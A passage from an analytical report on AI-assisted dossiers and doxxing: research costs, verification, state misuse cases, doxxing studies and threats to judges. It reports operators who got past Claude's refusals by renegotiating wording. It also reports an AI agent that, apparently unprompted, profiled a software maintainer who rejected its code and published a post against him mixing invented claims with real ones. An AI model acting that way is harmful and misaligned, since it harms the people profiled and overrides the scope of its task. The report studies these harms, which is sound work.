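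Several differences help explain why IcebergExplorer cost less than $3 and Paleka's agent about $100. The most important is probably what counted as success. IcebergExplorer got credit for any true fact it had not already recorded. The largest categories were accomplishments and online accounts, many of which scholars list on their own web pages. Paleka's agent had to answer specific questions about family, relationships and location, which people are less likely to publish.

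IcebergExplorer's accuracy is the share of reported facts that were right, so it resembles precision. The study has no figure for recall because nobody had a complete list of the facts to find. The 88 questions come closer to measuring recall, since an agent that can choose its own facts can collect the easy ones and stop. The competition with the investigators showed how quickly the price rises once the easy facts run out.

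The scholars were also easier to research than most people. IcebergExplorer started with each scholar's university or employer, which often leads to a staff page with links to more information about them. For $3, IcebergExplorer produced a list of facts, whereas Paleka's agent wrote a document the length of a long magazine article and could pay for database searches.

At $72 an hour, the human experts' 18 minutes would have cost about $22, or $1.42 for each of their 15 facts. Gemini found about 89 correct facts for less than $3, or just over three cents each, making it more than 40 times cheaper per correct fact. But it reported nearly seven false claims per person, while the experts reported none.

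Savings were larger still on narrower tasks. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, by Du, Li and colleagues, describes a system that collects people's pseudonymous posts and infers personal attributes from them, at about a fiftieth of the cost of human profilers. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes a study of 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 users. Language models inferred the users' personal traits from the advertisements alone, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost of human analysis. In both cases, most of the work was reading and interpreting material from a known source, which takes people a long time but costs very little with a model. An open-ended investigation also involves searches that lead nowhere, which add to its cost.

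Researchers have no agreed way to compare these prices. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of 74 studies, found no standard benchmark for comparing OSINT systems. It also found that researchers had tested agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them. The invented girlfriend is an exception, but it is a single case.

### What it costs to check the file

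All these prices are for unchecked files. Suppose a $100 dossier makes 300 claims, or about one every 43 words. If 3% are false, the file contains nine false claims. If 13% of the false claims could do serious harm, the file contains about one such claim.

The user doesn't know which nine claims are false, so a careful user has to check all 300. At three minutes each, checking them takes 15 hours. At the investigators' rate of $72 an hour, that costs $1,080, more than ten times the price of the dossier.

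Checking removes most of the saving. The volunteers estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce a similar file, at a cost of $2,160. If that time includes the person's own checking, the AI dossier is about 22 times cheaper unchecked but only 1.8 times cheaper checked, when it costs $1,180. The earlier threshold model assumes that the *r*-th file is worth 10,000/*r* dollars, so the political group would order 99 unchecked files but only eight checked ones.

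The three minutes per claim is a guess, and the cost of checking depends heavily on it. Checking costs $360 at one minute per claim and $3,600 at ten, in which case the buyer would have done better to hire a person from the start. A claim with a working link to a clear source might take less than a minute. But when IcebergExplorer's volunteers reviewed their files, about 30% of the web pages it listed and 40% of the photographs failed the check. Inferences take longest to check because no page states them. If an agent inferred the location of a family home from café visits, the checker has to go through the posts and repeat the reasoning.

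A user can save money by checking only the claims that matter. A campaign that intends to publish ten of the 300 could check them in half an hour, for $36. It would still need to check that the whole file is about the right person. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that writes dossiers on scholars and the practical effects of their research. The agent starts by finding each scholar's profile pages, such as a university homepage or a LinkedIn account. If it picks the wrong profile, the mistake spreads to every publication, grant and summary in the dossier. Profiles are also the easiest part to verify, often at a glance, so the first few minutes of checking, spent on them, are probably the most valuable.

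That system also has a separate critique step, which flags contradictions, duplicates and weak sources before a person accepts or rejects the agent's summaries. Automated review could lower the 3% error rate cheaply, but a reviewing model may repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the file, such as identifying a cat as a sister, and leave the false claim in.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* recommends that models collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying it. A newspaper or a campaign with a lawyer has good reasons to work that way, though the verification will reduce its savings. The angry parent may not bother to check, and a fraudster who sends a thousand personalized emails can tolerate nine wrong details in each file because he expects most of the emails to fail.

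Governments that want files on large numbers of people face a harder choice about checking them. An office that compiled 1,000 of these dossiers a month would need 15,000 hours to check them, which is full-time work for more than 90 people. Hiring that many people would remove much of the advantage of using an agent, but without the checks the office would add about 9,000 false claims to its records each month, including some about people who merely share a name with a target.

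So the saving is largest for people who don't care about errors, which is bad news for bystanders in particular.

### Damaging facts and the cost of using them

None of these studies tested whether an agent can find politically damaging facts about real officials. Home addresses and hidden relationships can hurt a politician, but opposition researchers also look for missed votes, conflicts of interest and statements that contradict the record. Finding a contradiction requires knowing what the person promised and what voters cared about at the time, so an agent that can name someone's former partner may or may not be good at it.

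An agent researching an official also has more to read, and more spin to detect, than one researching a typical volunteer, because reporters, rivals and the official's own staff write about the official constantly. An agent can't read paper files in a courthouse or make the State Department answer a records request. Paleka and colleagues' competition took place entirely online, so it could not measure the value of such records.

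Researchers could test this by giving an agent and a team of professionals only the pages that existed before a past election, then counting how many of the later scandals each found. The main difficulty is that the model's training data may include coverage of the scandals. A recent local race would reduce that problem, since fewer people wrote about it, but it would also give researchers fewer known scandals to count.

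The studies also left out the cost of putting a dossier to use, such as a reporter's time and a campaign's advertising. If that cost is much higher than the cost of research, cheaper dossiers will change little in a Senate race.

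## Documented uses against officials, researchers and activists

Unlike the volunteers in the profiling experiments, the targets of real dossiers usually don't know that someone is investigating them, and the people who compile the files rarely explain how they did it. Most evidence of real use therefore comes from AI companies examining their own users' activity. The largest collection is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Court records and the targets' own accounts add a few more cases.

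### Files on lawmakers and UN experts

One Claude user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, through an AI persona called "Deadshot". Anthropic links the campaign with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The user built detailed personal files on prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. The user also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report on human rights) who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

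In one campaign, Claude turned news topics and a standing file of political instructions into intelligence briefs and lists of targets. Several of these documents were intended for senior UAE officials. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and was instructed not to mention the UAE in either speech. About 300 fake influencer accounts spread the campaign's message.

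Anthropic doesn't say whether the facts in the files were true. They may well have been, since a legislator's votes, speeches and interviews would supply plenty of material. The user's clearest deception was to set up a front organization that copied a real one's identity and publish state-written human rights reports under its name. Research into how a Special Rapporteur does the job would pass the public-role test, and a government may answer its critics, but a rapporteur can't reply to a file that only officials have read.

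It is unclear whether anyone used the files. Anthropic's overview mentions ghostwritten testimony delivered in a live Council session, but in its detailed account of this case, Anthropic says it can't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. The detailed account reports no harm to any of the 18 lawmakers.

Anthropic traced an operation in Malaysia to an Istanbul technology company that sold election manipulation as a service. The operators used Claude to produce intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and several civil society groups, and Anthropic says the operators made up the allegations in them. When Claude identified one document as political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued. They also ran about a thousand fake accounts, though Anthropic found no sign that the material spread into real communities.

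Even this operation needed accurate records. It used census data and millions of voter records to target messages about race, religion and royalty at each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

In a third case, a French-speaking hacker acting independently of any government used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker then built "fafsearch", a dark web search engine that combined the stolen material with older leaks, including national health identifiers. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Much of the data was probably accurate, because it came from organizations' own databases, but it had never been public. Anthropic doesn't know what visitors did with it.

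One person had built a people-search site for political enemies, without any accomplices who might have objected.

Another user, linked to Iran, used the captions of public military photographs to compile a roster of American personnel for a handbook on targeting US naval forces.

### Religious leaders and political dissidents

The Chinese religious affairs operation that once employed many teams of analysts targeted both public figures and private citizens. They included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One target was an instructor at a college affiliated with the movement.

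Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates in Chinese. Each template had fields for the target's China-related activities, any scandals, and a *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handle", the Communist Party's term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operators also collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. The files combined what David Douglas calls delegitimizing and targeting material.

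The personal details had to be accurate to be useful, but the operators wanted a slanted interpretation. They told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and call Falun Gong an "evil cult". Anthropic doesn't report what happened to anyone in the files.

The figure of thousands of investigations a month, which appears in Anthropic's overview of surveillance trends, is hard to interpret. The detailed account describes one operator running four workstreams, but it doesn't give the number of files or define an investigation, which could mean anything from a paragraph in a daily digest to a full dossier on a cardinal.

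Anthropic found two linked units in Iran with ties to the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those profiles involved Claude. That unit ran a social network analysis, which typically maps who replies to or reposts whom, on 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

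The tweets were real, but calling someone an opponent of the government is an inference, and a mistake could put a bystander under surveillance. Both units logged what they collected in a shared system called Arman, where a person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, with a tab labeled "action". Anthropic doesn't say what actions followed for the 39.

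Several smaller cases in the same collection involved files on named people or closely defined groups.

| Who ran the operation | Whom it targeted | What Claude did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese police academy student | Ten private citizens in China | Refused at first, then named them for measures such as coercive questioning | None reported |
| A local Chinese state security bureau | Activists and rights groups abroad | Profiled activists and wrote daily briefings | None reported |
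| Probably a contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria and people with access to Uyghur fighters | Looked for money troubles and relatives in Xinjiang, then wrote recruitment messages in Arabic | Some targets replied |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK | People inside Iran | Sorted them by traits such as city, job and arrest history, and imitated a real activist in chats | Contacts apparently didn't know AI was involved |
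| An Iran-linked user | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Added details to an existing list of targets | None reported |

The security bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organizers publish such details for their supporters, but an intelligence officer can use them to photograph the people who attend.

In the MEK case, an opposition group was building files on people who live under the government it opposes, whereas usually it is a state that watches its dissidents. A list of Iranians sorted by political views and past arrests could be very dangerous to them if it leaked, even if the group meant them no harm.

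Most of the other targets belonged to groups that these governments had pursued for years, which fits the view of Anthropic's Jacob Klein that AI hasn't fundamentally changed whom states target. The ten private citizens fit that view less well, because the user expected them to cause trouble by petitioning or protesting, and a busy police force might not have had time for them.

### A Chinese official's status reports

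OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

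As far as is known, the user mainly had ChatGPT edit reports on what the police called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing people.

One was a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The user called it the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and OpenAI matched the name to the logo of a site it had first exposed in May 2024. This is doxxing, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that AI compiled the personal details.

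Other tactics relied on lies. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also falsely linked three dissidents to a sex scandal. One of them, Wang Dan, had previously been accused of sexual abuse, so the smear built on an allegation that readers could look up, adding false claims and implicating two more people.

The user claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in a single province. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user's reports mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly on Chinese open-weight models, whose use OpenAI could not observe. A government with this many staff was able to harass its critics before agents reduced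 the labor needed for research.

The results were mixed. One update reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether, though an official writing to superiors has reason to exaggerate. OpenAI could confirm only small parts of these claims. X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, as the user said, but the account was still active at the end of November 2025.

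The worst harm in the reports happened offline. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, and police arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI's other cases involved simpler requests. In *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned public information that answered neither question. These results are more than a year old, and an agent that could search widely and compare sources might do better. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators probably working for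 a Chinese contractor asked for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and for comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks. Most posts that OpenAI traced to the wider operation drew little or no response.

### Canary Mission and the student visa cases

The best-documented case of a dossier leading to serious harm involves Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that publishes personal information about students, professors and organizations it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. In March 2025 the investigative arm of ICE assembled a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names of campus protesters and others. At least 75% of the team's leads came from the site. No court has found that AI played a part in the case.

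*Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, based on the findings of an earlier trial in Massachusetts. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names. Senior officials approved almost every name investigators referred to them for action such as revoking a visa or starting a deportation. Agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, Rümeysa Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, all of whom already had Canary Mission profiles.

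According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*, the team produced around 200 reports, and the files shown in court cited students' Canary Mission profiles. The institute represented the plaintiffs in Massachusetts, but its count is consistent with the court's figure of 5% of 5,000, or 250.

The accuracy of the files varied from part to part. The government's grounds for the arrests included attending protests, posting on social media and publishing op-eds, which are mostly easy to confirm, but the claim that these acts amounted to supporting Hamas was an interpretation. Officials acknowledged that none of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for a terrorist group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* adds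 that the letters referring students to the State Department largely repeated unverified allegations from the reports.

News reports in March 2025 said that the State Department planned to use AI to search visa holders' social media accounts. The court's findings on the Tiger Team describe human analysts reviewing names and don't mention AI. Trial testimony showed that ICE had to take analysts off work such as counterterrorism to get through the list. The people behind a public website had already done the slow work of choosing whom to watch and collecting evidence against them.

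The case is still relevant to AI because it shows that an agency will act on ready-made files. The Massachusetts court called the review "essentially frictionless". Once a name was on the list, almost any online sign of pro-Palestinian activity could lead to action. An AI agent could make such a list for any cause. At the $100 that an AI dossier cost in the volunteer study, files on 5,000 people would cost $500,000, a small sum for a federal agency and one that a wealthy donor could afford.

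The harm also extended to people who were not arrested. One plaintiff in the California case, a foreign student called Jane Doe, had a Canary Mission profile but knew of no immigration action against her. After reading about the arrests, she deleted a social media account and stopped going to protests. Her only remaining public sign of support for Palestinians was a pair of watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off. Foreign students at the Stanford Daily refused assignments, quit, or asked the newspaper to remove their articles.

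Doe stayed silent because she feared the government's power to deport her, and the profile gave her a reason to think officials could find her. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Massachusetts judge described a "breathtaking" conspiracy by two cabinet secretaries to violate international students' free speech rights. In August, the California court ruled that the government could not use the two immigration provisions at issue to punish protected speech.

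### Academics, policy analysts and a software maintainer

In January 2024 Claudine Gay resigned as president of Harvard after critics found passages in her work that closely matched other scholars' writing. She was also under pressure over her testimony to Congress about antisemitism. Days later the investor Bill Ackman, whose wife had just faced similar accusations, announced a plagiarism review of every current faculty member at MIT. He argued that an AI search would find missing quotation marks in almost any academic's writing.

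AI is not known to have been used in the research on Gay. Ackman's announcement matters because he proposed to search everyone's work without first suspecting anyone in particular. The matches such a search finds can be real, but deciding whether they amount to plagiarism takes more care. Copying a description of a standard method is much less serious than stealing an idea, and a list of 50 matches may not distinguish between them.

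OpenAI banned accounts, probably based in China, that wrote emails offering paid consulting work to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, apparently to recruit them. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and told ChatGPT to personalize an email with details from it. The consulting firm appears to have been a front. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

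In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name, apparently not on behalf of any client. Shambaugh, an engineer, is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. After he rejected a code change the agent had submitted, it looked through his past contributions and wrote the post, accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his territory. By Shambaugh's account, the post mixed real details with invented ones and guesses about his psychology.

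The known harm was limited, and Shambaugh could respond publicly. It is hard to be sure how much a person steered the agent. But the case does not fit the threshold model, in which somebody wants a file and decides whether it is worth the price. The agent's task was to contribute code, and it apparently compiled the file on Shambaugh because its contribution was rejected. If agents sometimes do this on their own, people could become targets for getting in a program's way, even if no human holds a grudge against them.

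### Missing cases and unknown harm

The companies' cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel threats, which "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI calls its 2025 cases a "limited snapshot". Neither company can see what people do with models they run on their own computers, and Axios reports that some of the users Anthropic blocked moved to such models. The cases can't show whether AI profiling is becoming more common or which governments do it most. China and Iran appear often, but that could partly reflect where investigators look.

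Outsiders can check only the parts of an operation that left traces elsewhere. OpenAI found the hashtags and the dissident website that its user had described, which supports that account. Anthropic's description of a commercial surveillance platform resembles a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories exposed in 2023. Most of the private files have no such confirmation. Both companies also stand to gain from these publications, which present them as vigilant, and OpenAI uses its own to argue for American leadership in AI. These interests don't discredit the reports, but they are a reason to be careful with the few large numbers in them.

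Harm is even harder to trace. Anthropic says it can't see what happens to an influence operation after it goes live, and surveillance files may never leave a government office. A cardinal who is refused a visa may not know that a file exists, let alone that Claude wrote it. In most of these cases, the lack of reported harm means only that nobody was in a position to observe any.

The biggest gap in the documented cases is misuse by private individuals. Investigators are good at noticing hundreds of fake accounts or daily briefings written for a security bureau. An angry parent who spends one evening asking an AI about a county health officer leaves no such pattern, and each of his questions could have come from someone with a harmless reason to ask.

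## What research on doxxing shows about harm

Studies of doxxing cover ordinary victims better than AI companies' reports do. The companies' investigators rarely notice private individuals with grudges, but some of these people post what they find, and researchers can count the posts. However, the studies include far more teenagers and gamers than public officials, and the main ones predate LLM agents.

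### Files on text-sharing sites

*Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large count of "dox files", which list one person's private details. Over six weeks in the summer of 2016 and seven weeks the following winter, the researchers collected 1.74 million text files from Pastebin, 4chan and 8ch, websites where people can post anonymously. Software they trained to recognize dox files flagged 5,530 files, about 0.3% of the total, and 4,528 remained after they removed duplicates.

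These totals are approximate. When the researchers tested the software on files they had already sorted, 81% of those it flagged were real dox files. That share may have been lower in the full collection, where dox files were much rarer.

The researchers then read 464 of the flagged files.

| Information | Share of files that included it |
|---|---|
| Address | 90% |
| Phone number | 61% |
| Email address | 54% |
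| Details about family | 51% |
| Date of birth | 33% |
| Passwords | 9% |
| Social Security number | 3% |
| Criminal record | 1% |

Most of this information is what David Douglas calls targeting material, and people-search sites sell much of it. Criminal records, which campaign researchers look for early, appeared in only six files.

The targets were 22 years old on average, and 82% were male. Judging by the accounts listed, 53 were gamers and 17 were hackers. Only five were celebrities, a category that included presidential candidates and heads of large companies. When compilers explained themselves, they usually claimed to be punishing a wrong done to someone else (68 files) or taking revenge for one done to them (52). Five files had a political motive. The study therefore mostly describes young men in online feuds, although the angry parent would probably also claim to be punishing a wrong.

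To measure harm, the researchers monitored social media accounts named in the files. In the summer period, 17.2% of 87 Instagram accounts were made more private or closed, compared with 0.1% of 13,392 randomly chosen accounts. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the random accounts may have been abandoned, with nobody left to change their settings.

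By winter, Instagram and Facebook had made changes that hid more abusive comments. The share of doxxed accounts that became more private fell from 22.0% to 3.0% on Facebook and to 5.7% on Instagram. Snyder and colleagues attribute the drop to the filters, but the winter files also came from two additional sites, so the victims may have been different. Still, about 4% of doxxed Twitter accounts changed status in each period, which is some evidence that victims hadn't simply become less worried. If the researchers are right, a platform can reduce part of the harm even while the file stays online.

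### Effects on students and other survivors

*Doxing Victimization and Emotional Problems among Secondary School Students in Hong Kong* (Chen, Chan and Cheung, 2018) reports a survey of 2,120 students with an average age of 15. About 31% said someone had disclosed their photos or videos without consent, 15% their mobile number and 3.5% their home address. The students also answered a standard questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress.

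Students who reported disclosures tended to report more distress, but the link was weak. The strongest correlation, between disclosure of a mobile number and depression, was 0.148 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It accounts for only about 2% of the differences in depression between students. It also doesn't show whether the disclosure or the depression came first, since bullies may pick on students who are already unhappy.

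The definition may explain why the link was so weak. A quarter of the students said parents or other relatives had disclosed something about them, so a mother who posted a birthday photograph without asking could count as a doxxer. An average across thousands of such cases could hide severe harm to a few students whose details someone published to hurt them.

Interviews show severe harm more clearly. For *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had been doxxed in mainland China, after excluding cases that involved only insults, rumors or threats. After one man commented on a basketball game between China and another country, attackers called him a traitor and circulated his personal information on several platforms. Another participant's former partner reportedly knew people who could buy anyone's full profile, including relatives' details,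 for a few thousand yuan (several hundred dollars). Most of the doxxers were ordinary users, such as classmates, colleagues and strangers in comment sections.

The participants came to see privacy as necessary for their safety, and many felt they could no longer control where their information went. Because the researchers recruited people who had experiences to share, the interviews can't show how often doxxing leads to lasting fear.

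### How common doxxing is

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that there is limited research on how common doxxing is. Existing surveys often ask about something broader than doxxing.

*Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,001 American adults from December 2023 and January 2024. About 16% said that someone had at some point shared their private photos or information without permission, which would be more than 40 million people nationwide. By contrast, the count of dox files implies only about 18,000 new files a year on the three sites.

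The two figures measure different things. The survey would count a former partner who forwarded an intimate photo to a friend, while the software searched for lists of personal details posted in public. Definitions also affect counts on a single platform. *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) treats anyone who reshares private information as another doxxer, whatever their intentions, so one post that 1,000 people reshare counts as 1,001 cases.

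Two other surveys combine doxxing with other kinds of abuse, so their headline figures cannot show whether doxxing itself became more common. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), by ADL, a group that fights antisemitism, found that severe harassment had risen by four percentage points in a year, but it counted threats, stalking and swatting as severe harassment along with doxxing. In Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), 27% of 10,000 women reported online abuse of any kind, up from nearly a quarter the year before. Incogni sells a data-removal service, so it benefits when people worry about their exposure.

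### Threats against judges

Publishing a judge's address need not involve a threat, and someone can threaten a judge by writing to the courthouse without knowing where the judge lives. Chief Justice John Roberts discussed the two separately in a year-end report, according to Good Morning America. He counted more than 1,000 serious threats against federal judges in five years, which led to criminal charges against more than 50 people, and he also warned that doxxing was increasing.

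The US Marshals Service, which protects about 2,700 federal judges, publishes the number of threats it records. The figures below come from Straight Arrow News' *From pizza intimidation to murder attempts, American judges are under attack*, Bloomberg Government's *Federal Judges Got Over 500 Threats Since October, Marshals Say* (2025) and CBS News. Fiscal years start in October.

| Fiscal year | Threats | Judges threatened |
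|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 630 | Not given |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 364 by September 2 |
| 2026, to January 30 | 176 | 151 |

About one judge in seven received a threat in fiscal 2024. The total rose by 11% in fiscal 2025 but stayed below the 2023 peak. Security incidents that the Marshals classified as significant rose by 57% in fiscal 2025, according to Inkstick's *What's Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges*. The apparent increase in danger therefore depends on the measure.

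Even the figure for a single year can vary. *Threats to federal judges have more than doubled in 'alarming' spike* (Whitehurst, 2024) reported 224 threats in 2021 and 457 in 2023. The later figure of 630 for 2023 may reflect a different way of counting, since one investigation can name several judges and the same judge can appear in several investigations. Comparing 224 with 630 would suggest that threats nearly tripled, but the earlier figures show that they doubled.

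None of these totals shows how many cases involved someone who had found a judge's home. Between March and May 2025, more than a dozen judges received pizzas they hadn't ordered, Straight Arrow News reports. A delivery to a judge's home shows that the sender knows the address, even if no threat comes with it.

Marshals don't record what happens to local officials such as county health officers, or to scientists and activists, so researchers rely more on surveys and interviews to study these groups. The results can depend on who chooses to answer, since an official who has received a death threat may be especially keen to take part or too frightened to do so.

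### The Minnesota shootings

On June 14, 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, shot John Hoffman, a Minnesota state senator, and his wife, Yvette, at their home. About 90 minutes later, he killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband, Mark, at their home. He also drove to the homes of two other Democratic lawmakers. One of them, Kristin Bahner, was away.

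Police found several notebooks in the car of Boelter, who is accused of killing Minnesota lawmaker Hortman. According to an FBI affidavit described in The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025), the notebooks contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address next to her name. Boelter had also listed 11 data brokers, noting which sites were free and what information each one needed, and had written that "most property records in America are public."

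The list of people-search sites in Boelter's notebook did not by itself prove that he had used them. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* reported that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on his official legislative page. A year later, Boelter pleaded guilty and admitted that he had used people-search sites to find the lawmakers' addresses, as MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026) reports.

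His admission shows how he found his targets, but not whether he would have failed without the sites. The Hoffmans and Hortmans might have been no safer without them, because their addresses were available elsewhere. The sites probably mattered more for other people on his list, since he could look up dozens of officials the same way, whether or not they had published an address.

An older case shows that a determined killer could find a victim's address without such sites. 404 Media recalls that a man who stalked the actress Rebecca Schaeffer hired a private investigator, who got her address from motor vehicle records. The man then murdered her, so having to involve another person did not prevent the killing.

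Jeff Jockisch, whose company sells digital protection to executives, told The Record that data brokers "get people killed every day" and that police don't look for the connection. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and one murder case can't confirm it. But if police seldom check how attackers found their victims, the number of known cases will be lower than the actual number.

At the sentencing in July 2026, Hoffman said that he and his wife, both survivors, still had injuries and trauma that affected their sleep, according to MPR News' *Vance Boelter gets 2 life terms, no parole for Minnesota lawmaker shootings* (2026). The family had also felt compelled to make their home more secure.

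### Whether easier lookup causes more harm

Boelter's case shows that lookup tools can help a killer, but neither that case nor the yearly count of threats can show whether attacks become more common as those tools improve.

Suppose 500 people email threats to judges in one year and 10 people turn up at judges' homes. The next year, easier address lookup doubles the home visits to 20, while a quieter political season cuts the emails to 450. The total falls from 510 to 470, even though home visits, which depend on knowing an address, have doubled. Political conflict could also raise the total in a year when lookup hadn't changed.

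Politics changed in 2025. Judge John Coughenour, who has been on the bench for 40 years, told CBS News that he had never seen a president and his staff call judges monsters. The Law Reporters' *Threats Against Judges' Families Are Undermining Trust and Confidence* recounts that someone swatted Coughenour's home after he blocked an executive order. Whoever did it needed both his address and a reason to be angry. If more judges suffer such attacks, the count alone can't show how much of the increase is due to easier lookup and how much to greater anger.

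The counts also lack a useful denominator, because nobody knows how many people look up a judge's address in a year or how many of them mean harm. Dividing threats by the number of judges gives a risk per judge, which is worth knowing, but doesn't show whether judges with exposed addresses face more danger than those without.

A better test would follow officials before and after their addresses are removed from the internet. The federal courts already have a program that removes judges' personal details. The U.S. Marshals Service's *First Interim Response Letter USMS Feb. 2026* (2026) quotes a records request for the number of judges enrolled, the number eligible and the number of pieces of data removed each year. Researchers could combine such figures with records of what happened to each judge.

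Comparing incidents before and after judges enroll could make the program look more effective than it is, because judges often have most reason to enroll just after a frightening incident, and such incidents may become less frequent afterwards anyway. Comparing enrolled judges with other judges could produce the opposite error, because those who enroll may have more enemies to begin with. If the program had a waiting list, the courts could enroll judges in random order and compare those already enrolled with those still waiting. The comparison should count only incidents that require a home address, such as swatting and unwanted visits, instead of all threats.

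Even this test might take years. Suppose half of the 2,700 judges have their addresses removed, and that 2% of judges would otherwise experience an incident at home each year. If removal prevented a third of these incidents, the protected group would have about 18 a year and the other group 27. But if removal did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the program's favor about one year in eight. Murders are too rare to study this way. Police officers or election officials would make a larger group, though their risks may differ from those of judges.

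Snyder and colleagues found services that would compile someone's name, address, email and social media accounts for as little as $5, years before Paleka's agent matched professional investigators for $16. An agent therefore can't save an attacker much money on a basic dox. It makes more difference when the attacker wants information that no cheap service sells, such as the health officer's Tuesday rehearsals, or when brokers don't have the target's address. If AI is increasing physical harm, researchers should look for it first among people who used to be hard to find.

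### People who leave public life or stop speaking

Someone may give up a public role without ever meeting an attacker. This chilling effect is hard to measure because researchers have to find out what people would otherwise have said or done.

The closed accounts in the study of dox files are useful evidence because the researchers observed them directly rather than relying on victims' accounts of their feelings or their memories. But a person who makes an Instagram account private may just be taking a sensible precaution and may go on speaking elsewhere.

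Most other evidence comes from people's own accounts. Zhan and colleagues cite a study in which 43% of users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, censored themselves to avoid privacy risks or cyberbullying. Fear of doxxing is only one part of that general caution. Jane Doe, in the California student visa case, stopped protesting, but she feared deportation, so her experience can't show how much a Canary Mission profile would silence a citizen.

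Judge Abudu described a similar effect on recruitment. She said that if the threats were meant to discourage people from joining the profession, they were "getting close to doing just that", according to The Law Reporters. She may have heard this from lawyers who decided not to apply, but her remark doesn't show how many there were. Kristin Bahner described the opposite reaction in court, telling Boelter that he had changed her but that she and her colleagues were "stronger, more united". Her statement doesn't measure the effect either, because people sometimes speak bravely in court and later decide not to run again.

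Surveys of serving officials miss everyone who resigned or never ran, so they could understate the chilling effect even if every answer is honest. They could also overstate it, because many people who say they are thinking of leaving will stay.

Researchers can rely less on such statements by counting resignations, candidate filings and public appearances before and after an exposure, and comparing the counts with those for similar officials who weren't exposed. They would still need interviews to learn why people left. The health officer, for example, might tell the county that she wanted more time with her family, particularly if she didn't want the person who wrote the note to know that it had worked.

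## What AI companies and online platforms forbid, and what they can enforce

The angry parent needs an AI company's model to compile a file on the health officer, unless he runs one himself. He also needs an online platform if he wants an audience for the file. Most of these companies forbid what he is doing, but they have difficulty distinguishing him from the millions of users who ask similar questions for harmless reasons.

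### What AI developers forbid

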